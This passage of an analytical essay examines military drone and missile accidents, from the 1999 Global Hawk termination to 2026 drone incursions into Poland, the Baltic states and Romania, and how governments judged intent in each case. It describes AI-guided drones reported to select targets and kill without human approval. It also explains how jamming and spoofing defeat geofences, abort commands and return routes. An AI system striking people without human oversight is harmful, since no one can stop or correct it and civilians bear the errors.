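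Officials often blame jamming when a drone crosses a border, but they seldom publish the data that would show whether they are right. The effect of bad navigation data is better documented in an accident far from any enemy. In June 2017, a Global Hawk on a ferry flight over California had trouble with one of its navigation devices, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B GLOBAL HAWK ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*. The drone went into an abnormal flight condition, flew faster than its structure could withstand, and broke up in the air.

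### The safeguard that destroyed a Global Hawk

A flight-termination system lets safety officers deliberately crash a drone if it heads for a populated area. On 29 March 1999 such a system destroyed a Global Hawk that had nothing wrong with it. The aircraft, still in development, had taken off from Edwards Air Force Base in California on a simulated mission. The pilot of the F-16 following it saw it roll onto its back and dive into the desert. Thompson, writing in *Time*, reports that it had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a death spiral. It had carried out its termination sequence correctly, but nobody in charge of the flight had ordered it to.

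NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the Global Hawk received both the arm command and the destruct command from a range that had no part in the mission. According to the manufacturer's account, reported by Norris, another team was testing its own termination signal more than 250 kilometres away. AP (1999) reported that the Air Force's investigators concluded the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

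The altitude matters because a transmitter on the ground can normally reach only aircraft above its horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. A drone at 300 metres is within reach of transmitters up to about 70 kilometres away. At 41,000 feet, or about 12,500 metres, that distance is about 460 kilometres. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* concludes that unencrypted termination signals become more dangerous as drones fly higher. FlightGlobal explains that the rules, written for lower flights, required teams to coordinate their frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas.

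An Air Force officer said that no one was to blame. The Air Force stopped using the signal system and changed its flight procedures. Perrow's warning that extra safety devices add parts that can interact fits this accident well, but this termination system had a narrower flaw. The aircraft could not distinguish its own team's command from another team's, and an encrypted command addressed to one aircraft would have prevented the loss. An enemy would look for the same weakness in wartime.

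### Software faults and wrong settings

Some software faults appear only after a machine has been running for longer than its testers expected. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, so each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. Over 100 hours of continuous running, 3.6 million of these errors added up to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

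Specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding, a political scientist, thinks many accidents result from such gaps between the people who write military software and the people who use it. Perrow's followers look for unexpected interactions between parts, while a rival school, which studies "high reliability organisations" such as the American nuclear submarine force, looks at training and culture. Ding thinks both approaches start too late because they examine the weapon only once it is in service.

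American armed forces have usually bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test the product, and users comment only near the end. By then it may cost too much to correct a confusing display or a fault found in testing. According to a study of military aviation mishaps cited by Ding, between 70% and 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the first stage, when designers settle the concept.

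A fault can go uncorrected for years if investigators look only at the crew. The Navy's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

Ding's evidence for a better method is the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. An Air Force software team that worked closely with its users repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours, during an operation of 2,627 flights. But that was one mission, and a failure there would have meant a plane landing in the wrong country rather than a shootdown, as Ding acknowledges. He also didn't study any waterfall-built system that had run safely for decades, so his cases can't show how much the waterfall process raises the risk. They do show that crews sometimes inherit a fault that someone else had already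 found. The specification also needs to cover what a drone does when the fighting stops. If nobody raises this while the contractor is writing it, crews may discover the omission only after a truce begins.

A software fault can also make a machine move after it has apparently finished its task. In December 1999, another Global Hawk landed at Edwards, came to a full stop, then accelerated and ran off the main runway, collapsing its nose gear. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that investigators blamed a software glitch.

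Wrong settings leave a different kind of record, because the machine carries out a valid command. The best-documented case in Ding's study is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly to port near Singapore in August 2017 and struck an oil tanker. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards and let crew at several stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The captain had grown used to this mode partly because he had not understood some of the automatic functions during sea trials. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

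Drone operators have made similar mistakes. Ding reports that some drones have crashed because the buttons for different settings looked too much alike. After such a crash, the flight log would show an operator giving an order and the drone carrying it out. If a government shared this log to prove that the crash was an accident, the neighbouring country might take it as evidence that the operator acted deliberately.

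### Mistaken targets

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 relied on friend-or-foe identification equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that should trigger an automatic reply from friendly aircraft. The equipment had performed poorly in training exercises. Testers had also found that the Patriot could misclassify an aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody corrected the fault or taught the crews about it. The crew that shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen aboard, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

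A different fault contributed to the loss of an American F/A-18 and its pilot. Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks, which engineers call ghost tracks. Between that incident and the earlier one, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The radar lock alone was enough to make him fire, even though he and the battery were on the same side. The three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

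A machine can also track a target correctly and still mislead its crew. The Vincennes's Aegis system recorded that the airliner was climbing, as it would after takeoff, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work it out in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for displaying the rate of change, but was overruled. Ding also relays a reconstruction in which the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the American plane instead of the airliner.

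### Orders that arrive late

No well-known accident investigation has traced a strike to an order to stop that arrived too late. A comparable delay affected the correction for the Patriot's clock, which reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after the Scud hit. The correction already existed before the strike and would have saved the soldiers if it had reached their battery in time. An order to cease fire can be similarly delayed between a capital and a launch crew.

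### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Artificial intelligence rather than a human pilot guided that drone, according to Ukrainian experts and officials interviewed for the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). They think operators programmed the drone, a small plywood aircraft called a Molniya, to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

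A Ukrainian forensic team, drone specialists and military officials examined the wreckage. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in the finding. Reporters saw debris from two other drones and photographed the Nvidia minicomputer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The claim that this drone was of the same type as the other two, and the account of what its code contained, therefore come only from the Ukrainian investigators.

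The minicomputer does not prove that a drone selects its own targets. In June 2025 a Ukrainian electronics specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, published photographs of a Shahed attack drone that carried the same Nvidia model. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reported that this drone also had a radio modem through which Russian operators could steer it from up to 150 kilometres away.

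The missing antennas are better evidence. Investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, and the fatal drone was one of about six that emitted no radio signals. Radio silence alone would not rule out a receiver, which can listen without transmitting, but a radio receiver needs an antenna. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna and emit no radio signals. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Beskrestnov saying that Russia was still testing a fibre-optic Molniya. He describes the AI version as carrying only a camera and a computer. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that, three days before the strike, he warned that Russia was using the AI version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia.

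If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody could have called off this drone after launch, even for a ceasefire. The practical danger depends on how long such a drone stays in the air. The standard Molniya has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, so at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour it would fly for 24 minutes at most. A commander could keep those flights from running into a ceasefire by stopping launches half an hour before it starts. A drone that flies for eight hours and can't be called off would be much harder to reconcile with a ceasefire.

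Nobody has shown that the strike was a machine error. Ukrainian officials say that Russia aimed these drones at gas stations, and the operators apparently intended to reach one. The crash into the wall may have been a navigation error, the result of damage, or a near miss.

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. One Ukrainian developer claims that ten drones cut their own communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. It adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. An innocent government would then have no flight records to help clear itself.

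### How small error rates add up

No public source gives a reliable rate of serious errors for attack drones, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose one flight in 10,000 ends in a serious error, such as a strike on something the operators never meant to hit. A country making 30,000 flights in a month would average three serious errors. The chance of having none that month would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

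A large drone war could plausibly involve 30,000 flights a month. In June 2026 President Zelenskyy said Ukraine's long-range drones had struck more than 356,000 Russian targets in a year (Michigan Public, 2026). That is about 30,000 a month, although he was counting targets rather than flights, and no outsider has verified the total.

The chance of at least one serious error changes as follows with the number of flights and the error rate:

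| Flights | One error per 1,000 | One error per 10,000 | One error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,200 | 70% | 11% | 1% |
| 30,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

Cutting the number of flights by a factor of ten reduces the expected number of serious errors as much as making each drone ten times more reliable, and a government can cut flights in a day. To have a 95% chance of completing 30,000 flights without a serious error, an air force would need an error rate of about one in 585,000 flights. Probably no one could demonstrate such a rate for a plywood drone assembled near the front.

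These calculations assume that errors are independent, but software faults often are not. Suppose errors come only in groups of ten, because ten drones share a faulty update. The average is still three errors a month, but the chance of any error in a month falls from 95% to about 26%. Roughly three months out of four pass without an error, and in each of the others at least ten drones go wrong. After a quiet month, commanders might reasonably conclude that their drones were safe.

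### What engineers can build in, and why armies leave it out

Engineers can add limits that prevent some errors or make them harmless. Some government directives call for such limits, but every limit has some disadvantage in combat, and a force fighting for survival may decide that it can't accept it.

A geofence is a stored map boundary that the software compares with the drone's position. Outside the permitted area, the software keeps the warhead unarmed or turns the drone round. This stops a drone that drifts toward a border or has a mistyped target in another country. The check works only if the position is accurate. Jamming leaves the software without a reliable position, so designers have to decide whether the drone may attack without one. Spoofing is worse, because false signals can place the drone inside the boundary when it is over a neighbouring country's town. A camera that matches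 landmarks provides a separate check on position, and Ukrainian officials say that the Zaporizhzhia drone navigated this way with a computer worth a few hundred dollars. The military disadvantage of a geofence is that an enemy who learns where the boundary runs can put launchers just beyond it. Planners also have to redraw the map whenever the front moves.

An expiry time is simpler. The crew sets it before launch, and the warhead cannot arm after that time. This is the most direct protection against a drone that arrives after a truce has begun. A drone that flies 1,500 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour must leave at 15:40 to arrive by midnight. A headwind of 30 kilometres an hour would stretch the flight to ten hours, and the drone would reach its target at 01:40. With an expiry time of midnight, it would arrive unarmed. Jamming cannot interfere with an internal clock, but spoofing might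 if the drone takes its time from satellites. An expiry time does not help if diplomats agree on the truce after launch, unless the crew had already chosen an early one. In ordinary fighting, the same headwind would waste the drone, so crews have a reason to set a later time or none at all.

Self-destruction and disarming deal with a drone that has missed its target or run out of fuel. Self-destruction breaks up the drone or sets off its warhead in a place that should be empty, while disarming makes the fuse safe and lets the drone fall. Either can prevent a live warhead from landing in a village, though a disarmed drone can still kill someone it falls on. An internal trigger works without a radio link, but a false position reading can set it off over the wrong place. A radio trigger can be jammed, or set off by a stray command, as in the Global Hawk accident. A fault in either kind of trigger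 can destroy a working drone on its way to the target.

Another disadvantage of disarming a drone is that the enemy can recover it intact. Beskrestnov reported that the AI Molniya has a separate circuit that detonates it when someone opens the top cover. The circuit protects Russian technology but may kill whoever examines the drone, and it destroys evidence that could later support a claim of error. Ukrainian officials could show reporters the minicomputers because some of these drones had failed to explode.

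A drone that returns when it loses its link follows a stored route home or circles until contact resumes. This is useful for a surveillance drone that would otherwise wander over a border, but it also lets an enemy send every approaching drone home by jamming the link. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the drone may not find its way back. Spoofing can defeat the return route and the geofence at the same time because both rely on the same position data. Most one-way attack drones don't carry enough fuel to return from a distant target, and an armed drone that did return could endanger soldiers on its own side.

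An abort command lets operators stop a drone when they learn of a mistake or a truce. The drone needs a receiver and a way to check that the command is genuine, which the Global Hawk lacked in 1999. Jamming or distance can block the command. The modem on the modified Shahed has a range of 150 kilometres, so without relays, operators could recall the drone only during the first tenth of a 1,500-kilometre flight. According to Euromaidan Press, the designers of the AI Molniya left out the control link so that Ukrainian jammers would have no link to cut and detectors would have no radio signal to find.

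That argument is strong against a link that carries video and steering commands in both directions, but weaker against a receiver that only listens for an encrypted order to stop. Such a receiver need not give away the drone's position, and if the enemy jammed it, the drone would fly on as it does now. The designers would still have to pay for the extra parts and protect the codes, since an enemy who obtained them could stop a whole night's attack. This may not be worthwhile for a cheap drone that flies for 24 minutes, but the case is much stronger for one that flies for eight hours.

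Human approval of each strike is the main protection against wrong target recognition. The drone sends back an image, and an operator confirms the target or rejects it. Suppose all three monthly errors in the earlier example came from wrong recognition, and operators caught nine in ten of them. The expected number of errors per month would fall from three to 0.3, and the chance of at least one from 95% to 26%. Judging by the Patriot crews, operators may catch fewer when they have a minute to decide and have learned to trust the machine.

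Approval also requires a pilot for each strike and a working video link, and drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, as Kramer notes. A developer in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* argues that a computer can spot a target sooner than a human can. Others want to keep people involved. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that human oversight remained critical in Ukraine's decisions to attack.

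Jamming can stop a drone from receiving its operator's decision on whether to attack, so designers must choose before launch what it will do in that case. If it attacks by default, human approval protects nobody where jamming is heaviest, but if it holds fire, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. An army could set its drones to attack by default in wartime and to hold fire when a truce is near, provided that crews can change the setting quickly and are told when to do so.

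## Peacetime cases: false alarms, misfired missiles and stray drones

Some errors get past every safeguard and reach another country, whose government then has to decide what happened before it has much evidence. In the cases below, that government was not at war with the country it suspected. Many of the recent cases happened near the war between Russia and Ukraine, where drones meant for one country have come down in another.

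### False alarms on warning screens

Nuclear early-warning systems have produced the best-known sensor errors. The errors of 1979 and 1980 occurred at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

| Date | What the crews saw | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Exercise data had got into the live warning system | Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president |
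| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | American bomber crews started their engines |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds | Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile | A Norwegian research rocket | President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase |

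The doubt lasted only minutes each time. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile. Petrov had no such confirmation in time, and judged the alarm false partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In 1995, the Russians tracked the rocket until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how seriously Moscow took the alarm. The rocket had worked as intended, and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

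During the 1979 alarm, American forces began to react to an attack that the Soviet Union had not launched. Soviet leaders learned of the alarm only afterwards, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter in a private letter.

### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it had developed with Russia. The missile turned toward Pakistan, flew more than 100 kilometres into the country and crashed near the small city of Mian Channu. The flight took less than seven minutes, according to a Pakistani briefing summarised by the political scientist Christopher Clary in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published by War on the Rocks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls this almost certainly the first time one nuclear-armed state had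 accidentally launched a missile at another.

Senior Pakistani officers initially believed that India had test-fired the missile at a range in Rajasthan and that a malfunction had sent it across the border, according to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire*. There had been no test, but they were right that nobody had meant to hit Pakistan. Even so, Pakistan may have readied a retaliatory strike before holding back, according to reports cited by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Clary relays similar accounts, in which the preparations ended after the military examined the crash site and found no meaningful damage.

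India did not acknowledge the crash until 11 March, two days after it happened and a day after Pakistan's military announced it at a press conference. By several media accounts, India never used the hotline between the two armies, although a 1991 agreement obliged it to report an accidental airspace violation without delay. Clary suggests that Indian officials may not have known at first where the missile had landed, or may have hoped that Pakistan wouldn't notice.

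India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the Indian Air Force instead said that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and it dismissed them, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publication Janes. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* describes the more specific account that the Air Force gave when one of the three went to court. The Air Force said that a convoy was about to move as part of an inspection, and that its commander had not made sure the crew disconnected the missiles' combat connectors from a junction box on the launcher. It also said that the crew knew about the connection but did not stop the launcher's commander from carrying out the unsafe act that fired the missile.

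The dismissed officer, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, blamed two others, alleging that they had ignored safety messages and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Air Force rejected his account of the launch. It also told the court that it had avoided a court martial partly because foreign governments and others wanted the practical details. The only public record of the cause is therefore this dispute. Neither side describes a broken part, and India's first explanation was at best incomplete.

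Pakistan's Foreign Office summoned India's chargé d'affaires. It later put seven questions to India and demanded a joint investigation, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *India’s Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan Raises Alarm*. Pakistan took no military action. Its military spokesman said that the missile was "certainly unarmed" and that he was not attributing any intention to India. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) adds two reasons for the calm. A ceasefire that the two armies had renewed in February 2021 was holding, and Pakistan was more concerned with its border with Afghanistan, and India with its border with China.

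Pakistan held back even though it had apparently misread the missile's flight. *Lucky Break*, in The National Interest, cites Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that Pakistani officials misidentified the launch point and parts of the trajectory at their press conference. Suspicion persisted, and in September 2022 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once ran the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, said that "the launch was no accident". *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, an opinion piece in Pakistan's Express Tribune, goes further and treats the launch as a test of Pakistan's reaction time. India's two days of silence and changing account made that theory easier to believe.

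Both Clary and USIP ask what would have happened if India had accidentally launched the BrahMos in February 2019, when the Indian and Pakistani air forces were attacking each other's territory after a suicide bombing in Kashmir. Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, and India had reportedly threatened to fire missiles if he was harmed. A BrahMos crossing the border then would have looked like the threatened attack, and Pakistan might have responded before examining the wreckage, instead of waiting as it did in 2022.

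### Zagreb and Przewodów, 2022

On 10 March 2022, the day after the BrahMos flight, a Tupolev Tu-141, a Soviet-era reconnaissance drone weighing several tonnes, crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, Croatia. It had flown over Romania and Hungary, which are NATO members, as is Croatia. The crash damaged parked cars but hurt nobody.

Croatian leaders did not think that anyone had meant to attack Zagreb, but they could not establish publicly who had launched the drone. Ukraine had flown the type for years, but Ukraine and Russia each denied that this one was theirs, and neither has accepted ownership since. Croatian officials then said that investigators had found parts of a bomb in the wreckage, so what had looked like a lost spy aircraft might have been a weapon. Prime Minister Andrej Plenković directed much of his anger at Croatia's allies, who had not stopped the drone as it crossed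 their territory. The lack of an obvious culprit probably made retaliation less likely.

In November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early reports blamed Russia, and for some hours governments discussed whether it had struck a NATO member. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders said that Ukrainian air defence crews had probably fired the missile at a Russian one and missed. President Zelenskyy at first insisted that it was not Ukrainian. Poland blamed Russia for the attack that had led Ukraine to fire, and continued to support Ukraine. This is the only case here in which an error killed people in a country at peace. The deaths did not bring retaliation, but within a day Russia was no longer the main suspect.

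### The drones over Poland in September 2025

Early on 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives Prime Minister Donald Tusk's count of 21, most of them flying from Belarus, while other Polish officials said there were 19. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Nobody was hurt, but falling debris, probably from a NATO missile rather than a drone, damaged a house near Lublin. The wreckage seen by reporters and Polish authorities suggests the drones were probably Gerberas, which Russia can use as decoys or fit with explosives.

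Polish leaders concluded almost at once that Russia had sent the drones on purpose. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said he could believe that one or two had veered off, but not that there had been "19 mistakes in one night, over seven hours", according to Euromaidan Press' *Sikorski* (2025). President Trump told reporters that it "could have been a mistake", but Tusk contradicted him the next day, according to Reuters' *Poland says Russian drone incursions could not have been a mistake* (2025). Germany's defence minister and other European leaders sided with Poland, according to Sydorenko (2025), writing for the Warsaw Institute.

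Russia denied having targeted Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far, which the wreckage disproves. Russia's ally Belarus, rather than Russia itself, claimed that the drones had strayed by accident. The chief of the Belarusian general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, blamed Russian and Ukrainian jamming. He said that Belarusian forces had shot down some of the stray drones and had exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania. If true, this counts against the theory of a coordinated plan, unless Belarus was providing cover for one.

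Sikorski's argument depends on whether the 19 drones went astray separately. He said that 400 drones crossed into Ukraine on the same night, according to Daily Sabah's *Poland’s Tusk rejects Trump’s accidental drone strikes claims*, so nearly one in twenty of the total ended up in Poland. If each drone had a 1% chance of drifting into Poland, independently of the others, about four would be expected to do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be roughly one in ten million. The count therefore rules out 19 separate accidents, but not a common cause such as heavy jamming on one route or a mistake in a shared route file, although that cause would have had to last, or recur, for seven hours.

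The direction of flight would be better evidence. Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* (2025) relays a report by the German news agency dpa that at least one drone was heading for the airport at Rzeszów, the hub for military aid to Ukraine, and that military officials therefore considered an accident unlikely. But the report relies on unnamed NATO sources, and Poland's government has said far more about its conclusion than about the flight data behind it. A deliberate incursion is more likely than an accident, but that remains a judgement.

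NATO responded without first settling whether Russia had intended the incursion. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it reckless and unacceptable either way. Poland invoked Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which lets a member that feels threatened call for consultations, and the UN Security Council met at Poland's request. Two days after the incursion, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a new air defence mission on its eastern flank. No NATO member attacked Russia in response, but Sikorski said Poland's reaction would have been "much tougher" if people had been killed or injured, though he would not say how.

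### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine intensified its attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones came down in NATO countries. On 25 March one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant and another crashed in Latvia. A few days later Finland sent up fighter jets and identified a flying object as a Ukrainian AN-196. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said that heavy Russian jamming might explain the drone's presence. This account comes from a Reuters timeline in Ziarul de Gardă's *Incursiunile dronelor provoacă teamă și haos de-a lungul frontierelor NATO*.

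Officials usually established within days whose drones they were. Estonia found debris on 31 March, and the next day its military said that the drones appeared to have come from Ukraine and been heading for Russia. After two drones crashed in Latvia on 7 May, Ukraine confirmed within three days that they were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare. On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a drone over Estonia, about 15 minutes after it had crossed the border from Russia. Ukraine apologised the same day and said that Russia was redirecting its drones into the Baltic states. Estonia's military also reported heavy jamming and spoofing at the time, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). This supports Ukraine's account but does not prove that jamming diverted this drone.

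In December 2026 Estonian Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He listed Ukrainian route-planning mistakes, equipment failure, and jamming or damage by Russian air defences as possible causes. Ukraine had told Estonia that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonian airspace, and nothing in the surviving wreckage contradicted this.

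Herem also argued from proportions. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia, and most of the 39 that crossed the border stayed for only minutes. If there were 4,000 such flights, about one in a hundred entered Estonia, a far smaller share than crossed into Poland on that single night in 2025. This is reasonable evidence of an accident but weaker evidence for any particular cause, because a state that occasionally took a shortcut through its neighbour's airspace would also send only a small share of its drones there. Herem had no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached Krabi, in southern Estonia, on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia.

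Moscow says Ukraine intentionally guides the drones across the borders, according to Știrile ProTV's *Finlanda a închis parțial spațiul aerian din cauza riscului unor drone ucrainene*. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that Russia also accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks. The NATO states reject this and generally hold Russia responsible for starting the war, but they have still put pressure on Ukraine. KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports* reports that Estonia's previous defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, told Kyiv to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible". The allies agreed that the incursions were accidents but argued about whether Ukraine was doing enough to avoid them.

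The worst political damage was in Latvia. One of the drones of 7 May exploded at an oil storage site in the Rēzekne region and damaged four empty tanks. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said the anti-drone systems had not been deployed quickly enough, and her defence minister resigned. His party then withdrew from the coalition, and Siliņa herself resigned on 14 May. The next day, Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people in the Helsinki region to stay indoors because of suspected drones, while President Alexander Stubb said Finland faced no direct military threat.

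The alerts continued into the winter. On the night of the Krabi flight, NATO scrambled jets after at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, and one warning covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). By then governments and residents were used to treating such incursions as accidents. They might well mistake a Russian drone on the same path for another stray Ukrainian one, at least until someone examined the wreckage.

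### The apartment block in Galați

Russian attacks on Ukraine's Danube ports have left drone debris in Romania for years. In November 2025, when fragments of a suspected Russian drone turned up five kilometres inside the border, President Nicușor Dan called the crash accidental, according to Kyiv Post (2025). The first injuries in Romania from such a drone came in the early hours of 29 May 2026, when a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, hit the roof of a ten-storey apartment block in Galați and its whole explosive charge went off. Two people suffered minor injuries and about 70 had to leave the building, as Romania Insider's *Ukraine war* describes.

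Radar crews had followed the drone into Romania, and two F-16s had been in the air since about 1:20 with permission to fire. The pilots let the drone fly on, and it crashed at about 2:00. Dan explained that shooting it down would have put civilians at high risk (Donmez, 2026, *Romania summons Russian envoy after drone crashes into apartment building*).

Romanian officials differed in tone from the first day. Associated Press' *Russian drone launched against Ukraine crashes in Romania, injuring 2* (2026) quotes General Gheorghe Maxim, speaking for the joint staff, as saying that the crash "is not an attack from Russia against Romania". It also reports that Dan called the crash an assault and wrote that there was "no ambiguity about the author and the cause". According to bne IntelliNews' *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block*, the government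 first claimed a deliberate attack and later had to withdraw the claim. Maxim's statement shows that the military, at least, did not make that claim.

Ukrinform's *Romanian president* reports that Dan gave a more exact explanation on 30 May, saying that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit the drone over Reni, a port just across the border, and that it had then changed course toward Galați. His acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, would not confirm this. Miruță said that radar had shown the drone approaching from the Black Sea and crossing the Danube, but that he could not say "whether it was a deliberate manoeuvre or a connection was lost". European Pravda's *Romanian government cannot confirm their president's claims that Russian drone was downed* (2026) quotes him as adding that whoever launches an armed drone has a duty to look after its trajectory.

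Russia disputed even the drone's origin. On the day of the crash, President Putin said that nobody could tell where it had come from without an expert examination. He suggested that it was a Ukrainian drone that had strayed because of a fault or jamming, and pointed to the earlier incidents in Finland and the Baltic states, according to Info.sk's *Putin popiera vinu za útok v Galati* (2026). Ukrainian drones really had strayed in those incidents, which gave Russia a plausible excuse. Two days later Romania published a technical analysis that identified the drone as Russian. The wreckage bore the name Geran-2 in Cyrillic, and its electronics, navigation equipment and fuel matched those of drones that Romania had recovered before, as ČT24's *Analýza potvrdila, že dron, který narazil do domu v Rumunsku, je ruský* reports. Why the drone had changed course was still unknown.

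Romania closed the Russian consulate in Constanța, expelled the consul and considered expelling the ambassador, according to Fakti.bg's *Romanian President*. It also asked NATO to speed up deliveries of anti-drone equipment. After a naval drone incident in the port of Constanța a week later, Romania instead sent Ukraine 14 questions and waited more than two weeks for the answers, according to Romania Insider's *Romania expects Ukraine to explain June 5 naval drone incident* (2026). Miruță said of the delay that Ukraine is "a country at war, still".

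The longer-lasting change was that the air force began shooting drones down. Romanian law had allowed the military to shoot down stray drones for about a year before Galați, but no pilot had used the power. By 16 August 2026 the country had shot down four, the latest a Geran-2 that came in from Moldova, according to Romania Insider's *Romania shoots down fourth Russian drone on national territory* (2026). Shooting drones down makes another incident like Galați less likely, but it also puts more missiles in the air over towns near the border, and these can fall on houses, as happened in Poland.

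### A shooting that Trump called a mistake

Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. This is a harder case because nobody has shown that any machine failed. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace. The United States said it was about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, outside the 22-kilometre limit of Iran's airspace. Each side published positions to support its claim. A navigation error could have led both to believe what they said, but there is no public evidence of one.

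The Revolutionary Guards presented the shooting as a deliberate warning. Trump nevertheless told reporters that he found it hard to believe it was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had been responsible, perhaps because a mistake would be easier to forgive. He also said that it would have made a big difference if the drone had carried a pilot. He still ordered a strike that evening but called it off, saying that an estimated 150 people would die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

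### How governments judged intent

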